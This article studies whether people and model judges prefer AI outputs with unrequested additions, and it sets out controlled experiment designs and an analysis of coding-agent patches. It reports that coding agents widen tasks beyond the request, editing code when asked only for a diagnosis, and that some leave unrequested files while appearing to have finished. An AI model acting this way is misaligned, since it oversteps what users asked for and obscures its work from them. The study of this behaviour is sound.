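# Do people and AI judges prefer outputs that do more than was asked? The controlled experiments

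## Unrequested additions and preference judgments

An unrequested addition is content, or a change, in an AI system's output that the request neither asked for nor needed. For example, a coding assistant might fix a bug and also tidy the rest of the file, or a chatbot might add several paragraphs of background to a plain answer. Whether evaluators like such additions matters because AI developers train and rank their models partly on judgments about which output is better. Training will tend to make additions more common if evaluators reward them and less common if evaluators mark them down.

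In a hypothetical case, a program splits a list of records across pages numbered from 0, and a user asks a coding assistant to number them from 1. Output A makes only that change. Output B makes the same change, adds an option to set how many records appear on each page, and renames two helper functions that other parts of the program call. Both outputs pass the program's automated tests.

An evaluator could reasonably choose either version. Somebody will probably want to change the page size one day, and B's clearer names help the next person who reads the code. But B also gives the user an option to read, check and maintain that nobody asked for, and some script outside the tests may still call the helpers by their old names. To find out which version evaluators choose, we have to measure the preference rate, the share of comparisons in which they choose the version with the addition.

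### Four kinds of extra

Output B contains two kinds of addition. The page-size option is a new feature, and the renaming is a refactor, which restructures code without changing what it does. An assistant might also have added supporting material, such as tests, documentation, or logging (a record of the program's activity), or explanation, such as a paragraph on why programmers often count from zero.

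Different kinds of unrequested additions affect the user differently. A reader can skip an extra explanation, and it doesn't change the program. An extra feature has to be maintained. A refactor has no immediate visible benefit, and it makes the requested change harder to find among the other edits. A single preference rate for "extras" would average over these differences, and could be near 50% even if evaluators loved added tests and hated added features.

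Developers of these systems already treat additions as a practical problem. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide from the maker of the Claude models, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, unnecessary abstractions and unrequested flexibility. It offers customers an instruction they can paste into prompts to discourage unrequested features and refactors, comments on code the model did not change, error handling for situations that cannot arise, and helper functions used only once. One line applies directly to output B: "A bug fix doesn't need surrounding code cleaned up." Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that this later model can also widen a task by adding steps outside the request, and it recommends stating the intended scope when the task is narrow.

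Researchers who study coding agents (models that edit files and run commands by themselves) tend to classify unrequested additions as misconduct. *Wink* (2026), a paper on getting coding agents back on track, has a category called "Unrequested Changes" that includes edits the user must revert. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports agents that leave unrequested test and drafting files while still appearing to complete the task, so checking only the end result misses those files. These labels suit a catalogue of failures, but they are less useful in a preference experiment, which tests whether evaluators mind additions and so must define them without assuming the answer.

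### Work that a request implies

Requests often leave out necessary work. Suppose a user asks for page numbers to start at 1 instead of 0, and the link to the last page uses the same counter. The link will point to the wrong place unless the assistant corrects it too. An old test that expects the first page to be 0 also needs updating. These changes are implied work, because the user needs them even without mentioning them, and an output that skips them has done the requested job badly. An experimenter who counted implied work as an extra would conclude that evaluators like extras, when the evaluators had only preferred outputs that did the requested job properly.

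Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, that a model should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its substance rewritten. Users also have standards they would not think to mention, such as keeping a program in the language it is already written in. Askell and colleagues want a model that notices other bugs while fixing the one it was given to point them out, but not necessarily fix them. By that standard, an assistant could make the page-number fix and mention in a sentence that the page size cannot be changed. That sentence is still an addition, but it is a small one and leaves the user to decide what to do about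 the page size.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also wants models to go beyond their specific instructions and understand what people intend, while staying faithful to that intent. Someone therefore has to judge where a request ends, because its wording alone cannot settle that.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has rather strict rules for one common situation, a developer asking a question about code. A developer who asks "Why is this slow?" is asking for a diagnosis. An agent that responds by speeding up the function skips the step where the developer decides whether the diagnosis is right and the repair is worth making. But a model can also do too little. Anthropic notes that when users ask Claude whether it can suggest some changes, it sometimes only suggests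 them even though the user wanted it to make them.

The same request can imply different work depending on the codebase. A new test for the page-number fix may be an extra in a script that one person will run twice, but it is implied work in a project that accepts no fix without a test.

### How evaluators record a preference

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of model judges (language models prompted to score outputs or choose between them) in software engineering, sorts evaluation into three formats: scoring one output by itself, comparing two, and ranking a longer list. Additions probably affect judgments differently in the first two formats. An evaluator who sees only the output with additions has to work out from the request which parts are surplus, while one who also sees an output without them can easily spot the surplus by comparing the two.

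*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training models from preferences, describes the usual rating scales. Evaluators may score a single output from 1 to 5. For a pair, they often use a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers commonly reduce the comparison to which output won before they train on it. An evaluator who found B badly bloated and one who very slightly preferred A's brevity are then both recorded as choosing A, without the strength of the preference or the reason for it.

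The people and systems doing the judging have different things at stake:

- **Users** judge in passing, with a thumbs up or down or by picking one of two answers. In the Code Arena of the public evaluation site Arena, they prompt two hidden models and vote for the website they prefer. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 such comparisons.
- **Paid raters** work through batches of outputs under written instructions from the company that buys the data. They will not have to maintain the code.
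- **Experts** bring professional habits to the task. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had 73 of them rate about 3,000 pairs of Python snippets that differed in complexity, commenting, modularity or readability. When the researchers had language models rate the same pairs, the models gave more extreme ratings and often diverged from the experts.
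- **Model judges** do the work where human review costs too much. According to Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, coding systems use them to rank candidate patches (sets of changes to existing code), sometimes before anyone has run the code.
- **Reward models** learn from earlier preference data to give any new output a numerical score.

A model judge's instructions can determine whether it prefers unrequested additions, so its preference reflects both the model and the prompt. The judge prompt in *BigCodeArena* (2025), a study of preferences over generated code, first requires every requested feature "without adding or omitting functionality". A judge that follows this instruction should mark output B down for its page-size option. But the same prompt also lists readability and maintainability among the things to consider, so the judge might give credit for the renamed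 helpers.

The judgments have two main uses, training and ranking. In the basic training recipe Lambert describes, developers first produce a model that can follow requests, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher. Any liking for additions in the preference data can pass through the reward model into the finished system, even if no one intended it. For rankings, public arenas use a statistical model to turn wins and losses in the votes into ratings. If voters favour outputs like B, models that habitually add things will rise in the rankings.

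### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to choose an output because it appears first or second. The standard check is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the outputs. If a judge picks whichever output comes first both times, the comparison doesn't show whether it prefers additions.

The strength of position bias varies widely between judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve model judges, the judges chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in 4.2%. They kept the same verdict after the swap 64.8% of the time. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, leaned most strongly toward the first slot. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no lean in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a very strong lean toward the second slot in Claude Haiku 4.5, which picked the second output in both orders 794 times and the first output in both orders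 once. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 language-model judges it tested. Human voters may also show little position bias. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs, and found that the model in the first position won 49.94% of them.

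Current judges still need to be checked for position bias. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that this bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality. Outputs A and B contain the same fix, so they are likely to be close. A judge that seems consistent on ordinary comparisons could still change its choice between them when their order is swapped. Running both orders takes little extra work, and Zhao and colleagues recommend it for code.

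### Why ordinary preference data cannot answer the question

Arenas and AI companies hold enormous numbers of recorded preferences, but counting how often outputs with extras win does not isolate the effect of the extras. The two outputs being compared usually come from different models, and the one with additions is also likely to differ in length, in polish, and quite possibly in whether it works. Each of these is a confound, another difference that could explain the preference.

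Length is the hardest factor to separate from unrequested additions, because adding something nearly always makes an output longer. In *PRIMEAPE*, model judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, and humans did so in 60.2% of the same ones. This gap disappeared when the two responses were within 25% of each other in length. When one was at least twice as long as the other, model judges favoured it on overall quality 9.1 percentage points more often than humans did. A judge that prefers the output with additions may therefore be responding to its length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that verbosity also biased the verdicts of all five of its newer language-model judges, from 2026, but this result does not show that they favour longer answers.

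Researchers can try to adjust for length after collecting judgments, as Zilinskas and colleagues did. Longer answers also tend to contain more bold text and lists. When the researchers adjusted only for other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 20.4% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 11.0% once they also adjusted for length and features of the language. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no sign that the adjusted ranking measured capability any better. Adjusting for length can remove real differences in quality, because a longer answer may be more complete. This problem is worse for unrequested additions, because the extra length is part of the addition. An experimenter can avoid it by using a filler control, which is a version padded to the same length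 with content that adds nothing.

Extra polish causes a similar problem. The renamed helpers might make B's programmer seem more careful, and an evaluator might then trust B's page-number fix more, even though the fix is identical. Judges of code respond to things other than the code. Zhao and colleagues kept the candidate code fixed and varied only cues in the judge's prompt. When the prompt contained a distraction, one GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between generated tests fell from 77.46% to 62.51%.

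Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is only the better of those on offer, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. In the medical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning responses were systematically longer than losing ones and tended to do worse on the criteria that mattered most for safety. In such data, an output with extras might win because it alone solved the problem, or despite a mistake that nobody noticed. The page-number example avoids this because both outputs pass the same tests, although tests catch only the errors their writers thought of. Arena votes usually come with no such check.

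*Interaction-as-a-Judge* keeps only Code Arena votes from people who spent between one and ten minutes trying out the two websites, which is more care than most voting requires. It also drops any pair whose outputs differ by less than 5% of their characters. That filter is sensible for predicting which website people prefer, but it removes some of the pairs most useful here, where a small addition might have been the only difference. As of December 2026, no known study holds correctness fixed, varies only the unrequested content, and collects both human and model judgments.

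## Designing a comparison in which only the additions differ

An experimenter can turn the page-number request into a controlled comparison by writing one correct answer and then editing copies of it, with one change in each, instead of collecting answers from different models. Output B from the earlier example is unsuitable because it combines two additions, and a preference for it could come from either.

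### A minimal version and a version with one feature

Suppose the program shows 20 records per page. The main change in the minimal version replaces `start = page * 20` with `start = (page - 1) * 20`. The minimal version also corrects the link to the last page and updates the old test, because the request implies both. To check that it contains nothing unnecessary, the experimenter can undo each change separately and rerun the tests, as Hu (2026) did with thousands of agents' patches in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*.

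The feature version is a copy of the minimal one with only the page-size option added. It has to pass the program's existing tests, but those use only 20 records per page, so they would pass even if the option were broken. One likely mistake is, again, forgetting to update the link. At 50 per page, 100 records fill two pages, but a link that still assumes 20 per page leads to page 5. The option therefore needs its own tests, with sizes such as 1, 50, 0 and a number larger than the whole list, and a person should also read the code. Evaluators should not see these tests, because they would count as a second addition.

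If one option were faulty, the comparison would test whether evaluators notice mistakes rather than whether they like additions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for model judges in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They define a judging error as a failure to assess quality and a bias as a systematic response to something irrelevant. Their benchmark adds one irrelevant attribute at a time, such as a confident tone or a made-up citation, and counts a bias only where the judge had originally chosen correctly. The researchers also have a strong model check the edited pairs, and they discard any pair in which the edit reversed that model's preference.

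That last filter would do harm here because it relies on a model's preference. Whether the page-number option makes the output better is the question under study, so the filter could throw out the most informative pairs. The pairs Zhou and colleagues use avoid this problem because people have already labelled one answer in each as better. Automated text checks have limits too. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, keeps an edited code answer only if at least 0.75 of its tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) overlap with the original. That rule rejects an edit that changes too much of the code, but it would miss a change from `(page - 1)` to `(page + 1)`, which breaks the program while leaving nearly every token in place.

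Evaluators need checking as well. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven model judges scientific claims with small edits. Some edits changed only the wording and should have left the verdict unchanged, while others made the claim go further than its evidence and should have changed the verdict. With the judges set to be about equally steady, they kept their verdict on 94.5% of the wording-only edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the others. A judge that calls every pair a tie would look unbiased about additions. The experiment should therefore include some pairs with an obvious fault, such as a version that still starts at page 0, to check that the judge is reading the code at all.

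Chen and colleagues also used models from three different families to write, verify and judge the edits, and had people decide what each edit did to the claim. The same division of labour makes sense for code, because if one model both wrote the page-size option and judged it, its verdict might be biased towards its own style.

### A filler control and a polished version

Suppose the minimal patch changes 6 lines and the page-size option adds 12 more. The filler control then also changes 18 lines, but its extra 12 do nothing for the user. They might be comments that restate each line, or the same calculation spread over several intermediate variables.

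Checks for invalid page numbers would not be suitable filler, because they are error handling, which is itself an addition. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) sorts the reasons why one working patch is longer than another. It gives unneeded error handling its own category, and it distinguishes doing more than the request asked from "doing the same thing in a longer way", which is all that filler should do.

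Even then, no filler is completely neutral. Some evaluators will credit comments as documentation, and others will find roundabout code irritating. It is safer to make one filler version with comments and another with roundabout code, then check whether the results agree. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) similarly added content to code to test whether irrelevant cues mislead model judges.

A refactor is harder to match for length. Renaming a helper function changes a line everywhere the program calls that function. This makes the patch much longer but barely changes the length of the finished file, so the filler has to match the length of whichever one the evaluator will read.

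The polished version has the same scope as the minimal one but better presentation. It might use a clearer variable name in a line that the fix changes anyway, and come with a neater summary. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) contains a suitable prompt, which instructs a model to improve one attribute of a response, preserve everything else, and then verify both. With code, somebody still has to inspect the result, because a model asked to improve readability could easily rename the helpers too.

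| Version | Correct page numbers | Page-size option | Changed lines | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Yes | No | 6 | Plain |
| Feature | Yes | Yes | 18 | Plain |
| Filler | Yes | No | 18 | Plain |
| Polished | Yes | No | 6 | Improved |

A small example shows why it helps to include both a version with filler and a version with the feature being tested. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) used one reward model to score several answers to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" scored highest. Others added filler ("It is Rome"), a true detail ("Rome, also known as The Eternal City") or a false one ("Rome, also known as The City of Love"). The model's running score fell as the true addition began and partly recovered once the phrase turned out to be correct, while the false addition lowered the score. One question and one model prove little about preferences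 in general, but comparing only a short answer with a long one could not have distinguished these cases.

### Why length cannot simply be subtracted

An alternative to the filler control is to adjust for length afterwards, much as AlpacaEval, a widely used test of chatbots, does. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) explains that AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate comes from a statistical model meant to remove the influence of response length from the preferences.

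An adjustment like that needs data in which length and content vary separately. If the data contain only the minimal and feature versions, an analyst cannot determine whether evaluators responded to the option or to the 12 extra lines of code that implement it.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers chose between them. The lawyers picked the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time. But that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers could have been choosing for quality or for length.

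The researchers then brought back 12 of the lawyers and showed them 300 of their earlier pairs. The excellent answers were unchanged, but the model had rewritten each weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. If being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent answer would have won 57.0% of the time at equal length, and length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 percentage points above chance.

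This is strong evidence that something about the longer answers appealed to the lawyers, but it does not show that they liked length for its own sake. Yang and colleagues point out that the rewritten answers may have contained more useful analysis. A filler control avoids this ambiguity as far as possible because the experimenter chooses extra text that is useless.

Other shortcuts fail in different ways:

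- **Keeping only pairs of equal length.** *reWordBench* (2025) compared responses that differed by no more than 3 tokens, which left between 100 and 250 pairs depending on the setting. Hardly any added feature would fit within 3 tokens.
- **Cutting the longer answer.** *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests, as one option, truncating responses to the length of the shorter one plus 20%. For the page-number pair, that would delete the option under study.
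- **Making sure the better answer is never longer.** RewardBench, a test for reward models, imposed this rule on some of its data. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter response was then correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge could do better than chance just by choosing the shorter one.

A filler control allows three comparisons. Comparing the feature version with the minimal version shows the total effect of the addition, including any annoyance at having more to read, and this is the choice a user would really face. Comparing the filler version with the minimal version shows the effect of useless length. Comparing the feature version with the filler version shows the effect of the option's content at equal length. But evaluators who dislike padding may choose the feature version over filler without caring about page sizes, so a high preference rate in this comparison does not mean that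 users would want the feature.

### One model for all the comparisons

A logistic regression can analyse all these comparisons together. A and B now stand for any two versions that an evaluator compares:

**logit P(A chosen over B) = b1(difference in scope) + b2(difference in log length) + b3(difference in polish) + b4(position)**

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A preference rate of 50% means even odds and a logit of 0, while 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1 and a logit of about 0.405. Each difference is A's value minus B's. Scope is 1 for a version with the page-size option and 0 otherwise, and polish is 1 for the polished version and 0 otherwise. Position is 1 if A appears first and −1 if it appears second.

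- **b1** is the effect of the addition when length, polish and position are equal. If b1 is 0.405, evaluators choose the version with the option 60% of the time.
- **b2** is the effect of length. Using the logarithm means that going from 6 lines to 12 counts as much as going from 60 to 120. If b2 is 0.3, doubling the length gives an otherwise equal version a 55% preference rate.
- **b3** is the effect of better presentation at the same scope and length.
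- **b4** is position bias. A positive value means that evaluators lean toward whichever version they see first.

Suppose evaluators prefer the feature version to the minimal one 60% of the time, but prefer the filler version to the minimal one only 45% of the time. The logits are 0.405 and −0.201. Both longer versions have three times as many changed lines as the minimal one, so the length effect is the same in both comparisons and cancels when we subtract the logits, giving a b1 of 0.405 + 0.201 = 0.606. The model predicts that the feature version will beat the filler version about 65% of the time. The raw 60% understates how much evaluators like the option because the extra length lowers that rate. If the filler version had also beaten the minimal one 60% of the time, b1 would be zero and length would explain the whole preference.

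Comparing the feature and filler versions directly checks this arithmetic. If the model predicts that evaluators will choose the feature version 65% of the time, but they choose it 52% of the time, useful and useless lines probably don't have the same effect, and a single coefficient for length is misleading.

The logarithm is also an assumption. Yang and colleagues found that the lawyers' preference for the higher-quality answer did not grow steadily with the gap in word count. It was 64.0% for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% for the quarter with the largest. The lawyers may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. Testing filler versions of several lengths would show which description fits better.

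The model should use the level of polish the experimenter assigned rather than evaluators' ratings of it. An evaluator who likes the page-size option may well rate everything else about that version more highly, including its polish, and adjusting for that rating would remove part of the option's effect. The model should also allow b1 to vary across evaluators and requests, since a page-size option may be welcome in one program and a nuisance in another.

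### How many comparisons the experiment needs

Suppose the true preference rate is 60%. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, so that if evaluators had no preference the experiment would wrongly report one 5% of the time, and 80% power, so that it would detect the real preference 80% of the time. The number of independent comparisons it needs is:

**n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194**

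The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Smaller preferences take many more comparisons to detect, about 780 for a rate of 55%.

Small experiments can easily miss a preference of this size. In *Do AI-Native Biotechs Need Departments?* (2026), which compares designs for AI systems in drug development, the full design beat a version without one component in 27 of 45 comparisons, or 60%. If there were no preference, a result at least that far from an even split would occur about 23% of the time (p = 0.233). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 73%. Forty-five comparisons were enough to show that another component mattered, because the full design won 44 of them, but there is no reason to expect such a lopsided result from a page-size option.

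Comparing two preference rates takes more data, because both are uncertain. An experimenter might want to know whether evaluators choose the feature version more often when a note tells them about the option. Detecting 60% in one arm (one of the groups in the experiment) against 50% in the other takes:

**n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 387 per arm**

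Comparing the feature version directly with the filler version takes 194 comparisons, far fewer than the 774 needed to compare each with the minimal version and then look for a difference between the two rates.

These figures assume that every judgment is independent, but a rater who likes extra features will tend to choose them repeatedly. If each rater judges *m* pairs and the correlation between judgments by the same rater is *r*, the experimenter has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 10 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the 194 comparisons become about 369, from 37 raters.

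Asking each rater to judge more pairs helps little. With 50 pairs each, the multiplier is 5.9, so the experiment needs about 1,145 judgments and still needs 23 raters. At this correlation, one rater can never provide more information than 10 independent judgments, however many pairs they judge. In the lawyers' second round, the 300 judgments came from only 12 people, and the 95% interval for the fall in the preference rate ran from 11.3 to 41.1 percentage points, roughly twice as wide as it would have been with fully independent judgments.

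Requests create the same problem as raters. If all 369 judgments concern the page-number fix, they give a good estimate of what people think of that page-size option but almost no evidence about added features in general. The experiment therefore needs many different requests, each with its own set of versions.

Running a model judge hundreds of times on the same pair does not produce hundreds of independent judgments. Repeated runs are useful for measuring the judge's consistency, which Zhao and colleagues recommend doing for code. In their tests, one general-purpose Qwen judge gave a verdict in the required format on only about 44% of inputs, while a small Qwen model specialised for code did so on about 99%. An experimenter should report these missing verdicts, since a judge may fail more often on longer outputs, which are the ones with additions.

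### Choices that can reverse the result

Two competent experimenters could test the same versions of an output and get opposite results, because several details of the procedure affect what evaluators notice and reward.

**Showing the versions together or separately.** When evaluators score one version at a time, the result depends heavily on the rubric, the list of criteria they score against. The added option earns no credit under a rubric that covers only the requested fix, and it may lose points under one that penalises irrelevant material. Yang and colleagues had lawyers use both methods. When comparing answers side by side, the lawyers favoured the one of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% with rubric scores, and they took a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7. The rubrics included deductions, and when the model GPT-5.4 applied them, the deductions offset the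 extra points that better answers had earned. However, the quick comparisons may have encouraged the lawyers to pick the longer answer.

**Allowing ties.** Both versions contain the same fix, so many evaluators may not care which they get. Suppose that, out of 100 evaluators, 25 prefer the minimal version, 15 prefer the feature version and 60 have no preference. If ties are allowed, the minimal version wins by 25 to 15. If every evaluator must choose, and 40 of the 60 pick the feature version because it looks like more work, the feature version wins by 55 to 45. For this question, it seems better to record ties and report their share alongside the preference rate. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* also suggests declaring a tie when a model judge changes its choice after the versions swap places. Those cases are better recorded separately, because always picking the first version is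 different from having no preference.

**Disclosing the addition.** Coding assistants often mention their extras in a closing summary, and an evaluator who reads "I also added a page-size option" is judging something different from one who has to find the option in the code. Mokhova and colleagues asked models to choose between descriptions, such as minimal or extensive commenting, and then separately between pieces of code that matched those descriptions. The two choices agreed only 25% of the time for GPT-5 mini and 27% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model judge that reads a label may therefore be responding to the label, and may choose differently when comparing the programs themselves. If the experimenter doesn't disclose the addition, it helps to ask human evaluators afterwards whether they noticed it.

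**Choosing useful or useless additions.** An experimenter could get almost any result by picking only useful or only useless additions. An option to change the page size is plausibly useful, for example, while an option to show page numbers in Roman numerals is mostly a burden. Before the experiment, people who know the project but won't vote should rate how useful each addition is. The regression can then have separate coefficients for useful and useless additions.

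**Choosing the evaluators.** People and model judges should evaluate the same pairs, because models may judge differently from both professional developers and casual users. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that model judges tend to focus on whether an edit made the requested change correctly and minimally, while developers also treat edits as chances to improve the code. Professional developers and casual users also have different things at stake, but expertise does not always change judgments in an obvious direction. In the legal study, side-by-side comparison did better than rubric scoring at every level of experience, but its advantage was smallest among the most senior lawyers.

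**Asking before or after use.** People may like a page-size option in a quick comparison but tire of it once they have to maintain it, or the opposite may happen. The experimenter should decide in advance which judgment matters.

Each of these choices could become an experimental condition, but every additional condition requires about 387 more comparisons, before allowing for repeated raters. Most experimenters will have to fix nearly all of these choices and vary one.

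### The closest published experiments

Mokhova and colleagues come closest to this design for code. Their dataset includes 765 pairs of Python snippets that differ in commenting and 706 that differ in modularity, meaning how far the code is split into separate functions. They took existing snippets with few comments or no separate functions and had CodeGemma-7B, a small coding model, rewrite them to have more. When they ran the rewritten snippets, about 14% produced output that didn't match the original's. They reviewed these by hand, attributed the mismatches to randomly generated test values and minor formatting, and kept all the pairs.

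Three experts read a note describing how the snippets in each pair differed, then rated the pair on a six-point scale with no neutral option. The pairs were matched, with some check on correctness, and both people and models judged them. But the evaluators saw a general programming problem rather than a request that set limits on the work, so it is unclear whether the additional comments count as unrequested. The comparison also had no filler control, so any preference for comments could be a preference for longer code.

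The study's analysis focuses on how far raters differ rather than how often the version with more comments wins. On the scale from 0 to 5, two experts rating the same commenting pair differed by 1.93 points on average. If they had picked ratings at random, with all six equally likely, the average difference would have been 1.94. The experts were not necessarily guessing, since people with strong and opposite tastes would also produce large differences. A preference rate near 50% for extra comments could therefore hide many developers who want them and many who don't.

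*Not X, but When* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, though in Mandarin prose. It paired answers that said "not X, but Y" when nothing in the context called for ruling out X with copies that stated only Y. Two model judges compared each pair in both orders. A strong preference for the version with "not X" scored 1, a weak preference for it 0.75, a tie 0.5, a weak preference for the other version 0.25, and a strong one 0.

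A Claude judge averaged 0.630 (95% interval 0.603 to 0.656), so it leaned toward keeping the unneeded words. A GPT judge averaged 0.519 (0.505 to 0.535), barely a preference. The judging rubric covered both concision and completeness. The study also made versions with the same content in a different order, which helps separate wording from content, but the copies without the correction were still shorter. Because there was no filler control, the Claude judge may have preferred the correction itself or just a slightly longer answer.

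## Separating needed from unneeded changes in real agent patches

In the page-number experiment, the experimenter writes the addition by hand. Evaluators may react differently to the additions that coding agents really make. Agents produce plenty of patches, but someone first has to work out which lines are the fix and which are extra. A patch's size is a poor guide to this. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* shows that agents' patches are consistently longer than developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, but the longer patches may just contain more tests.

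Hu used a method called Delta Residue Attribution to break down 7,660 successful patches. "Residue" is the part of a patch that the tests do not require.

### How the method works

The method starts from a trajectory, the record of everything an agent did during a task.

1. A program repeats the agent's file edits on the original code and notes which step last wrote each line. It drops the trajectory if the result differs from the patch the agent submitted. About 97% of the successful SWE-bench Verified trajectories matched.
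2. The program splits the patch into units. A unit is a block of neighbouring changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as a single unit. Each unit is code, tests, documentation, configuration, or comments and formatting.
3. The program traces each unit to the last step that changed any of its lines. Two fixed rules and a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then label that step as debugging, fixing or cleaning up.
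4. The program puts back the original lines of one unit, leaves the rest of the patch alone, and runs the task's tests. If a test fails, the unit is needed. If they all pass, it is unneeded.

A patch's score is the fraction of its units that are needed. Hu gives a made-up example in which a date-reading function should return nothing when it receives empty text. The agent submits the fix, a type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. Only undoing the fix makes a test fail, so the patch scores 1/4.

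The labels can be wrong in either direction. In output B of the page-number example, if the program undoes the renaming of the helper functions in only one place, the names no longer match and the tests probably fail. Every block of the renaming would then count as needed, even though the user needs none of it. Conversely, if no test checks the link to the last page, the correction to that link would count as unneeded, although the request implies it. An addition in the same block as the fix cannot get its own label.

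### How much of the code is unneeded

The patches came from 18 models, all running in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Of these patches, 6,728 were for tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 932 were for tasks in DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. Hu graded developers' own patches for the same tasks in the same way.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits, unneeded code 21%, and documentation 13%. On DeepSWE, where the tasks ask for new features, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

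The benchmark resets test files before grading, so an agent's added tests can't affect the result. Hu counts these tests separately from unneeded code, and many of them are useful. The researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the projects' existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's tests. The agents' tests also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. An evaluator who prefers a patch with extra tests may therefore have a good reason.

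For code alone, on SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the units in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers, four showed no clear difference, and three Gemini Flash models left more. On DeepSWE, the shares were similar, at 20% for agents and 22% for developers.

The 11% figure understates how much unneeded code many patches contain. A patch with only one code unit counts as fully needed by definition, and more than half of the patches had only one. Among patches with at least two, about 25% of the code units in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 27% in a developer's.

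Of the 3,987 unneeded code units, agents added 83% while writing a fix, 11% while revising one, and about 4% (154 units) while debugging. So most of the unneeded code was part of the solution the agent offered, and very little was left over from debugging.

Models differ a lot in how much unneeded code they leave. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code (the rank correlation between solving tasks and code necessity was −0.59). An evaluator comparing models could therefore appear to like additions when they only prefer the more capable model's work.

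### What the tests miss

The benchmark's tests label 33% of the developers' own code units unneeded. It's unlikely that developers wrote a third of their code for no reason, so Hu added a second check. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that call the changed code and print what happens. The researchers ran these scripts on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the unit, and on the developer's version. They did this for 3,559 of the agents' unneeded code units:

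| Effect of removing the unit | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changed, and the developer's version matched the full patch | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| Behaviour changed, and the developer's version matched the patch without the unit | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| Behaviour changed, with a mixed match or none | 302 | 8.5% |
| The scripts detected no difference | 408 | 11.5% |

About 89% of the unneeded units therefore change behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to those in the bug report, so a reviewer can't safely skip them.

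The 1,263 units in the first row probably include a good deal of implied work, because the developer's version did the same thing and the tests didn't cover it. The 1,586 in the second row are the best candidates for unrequested additions, because they make the program do something that the developer's fix does not.

When Hu reclassified the first group as needed, the comparison with developers reversed, with 7.5% of agents' code unneeded against 3.0% of developers'. But this recount favours developers, because any unit of a developer's patch that changes behaviour matches the developer's version by definition, and so counts as needed even if nobody asked for it. When Hu instead counted every change in behaviour as needed for both agents and developers, agents again had slightly less unneeded code, at 2.2% against 3.0%. I wouldn't use these figures to decide whether agents or developers over-edit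 more, because the answer depends on what counts as needed.

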